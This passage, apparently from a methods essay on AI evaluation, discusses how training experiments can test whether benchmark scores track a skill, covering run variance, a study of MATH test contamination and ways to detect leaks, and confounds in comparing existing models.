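The second row tests for an artefact. If one-step problems in familiar wording raise the score, the score depends partly on style. Every row should get the same amount of extra training, and the researcher should state the expected size of each change in advance. Each row needs several copies because training runs differ by chance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing four copies with four others gives a standard error of about 1.4 points. That is enough to detect a rise of 5 points but not one of 2.

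*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) is the study of this kind closest to the present topic, though it varied an artefact, contamination, instead of the skill. Researchers trained models on web text that included copies of MATH, a mathematics test. A single copy lowered the models' prediction error on the test below the lowest level that training on clean text could ever reach, according to the fitted trend. Contaminated models' performance also fell more than that of clean models when they chose words more randomly or had to write long solutions. A tester could therefore look for leaks by varying randomness and solution length, without seeing the training data. The results cover a single benchmark, and the researchers suspect that harder problems would take more copies to memorise.

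Zhou and colleagues' results provide a rough natural experiment on whether the scales separate reasoning from knowledge. Models trained to reason at length before answering had higher abilities in logic and quantitative reasoning, while knowledge mostly followed model size, as expected if the scales do separate them. But the reasoning models also did better on the scale for understanding other people's beliefs and intentions, which has only about 300 items. Either reasoning helps with such questions or the scale partly measures reasoning. The models also differed in size and training data, so a proper experiment would train the same base model with and without extended reasoning.

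Training rarely changes only one thing about a model. Training a model on extra puzzles may also make it follow instructions more closely or write longer answers, and either could raise several scores at once. Outsiders can run such experiments only on models whose weights they can obtain, and these are usually less capable than the best models.

Even a perfect experiment that changes a skill within a model doesn't show why existing models score differently. Reading lessons raise children's reading scores, but the differences among children in a class might still come mostly from eyesight. Similarly, a score could rise whenever a developer trains a model to reason better, while the gaps between existing models come mostly from which ones had been trained on the test. A researcher therefore needs an experiment to show that the score responds to the skill, and unconfounded comparisons between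 models to show that the skill explains their ranking.
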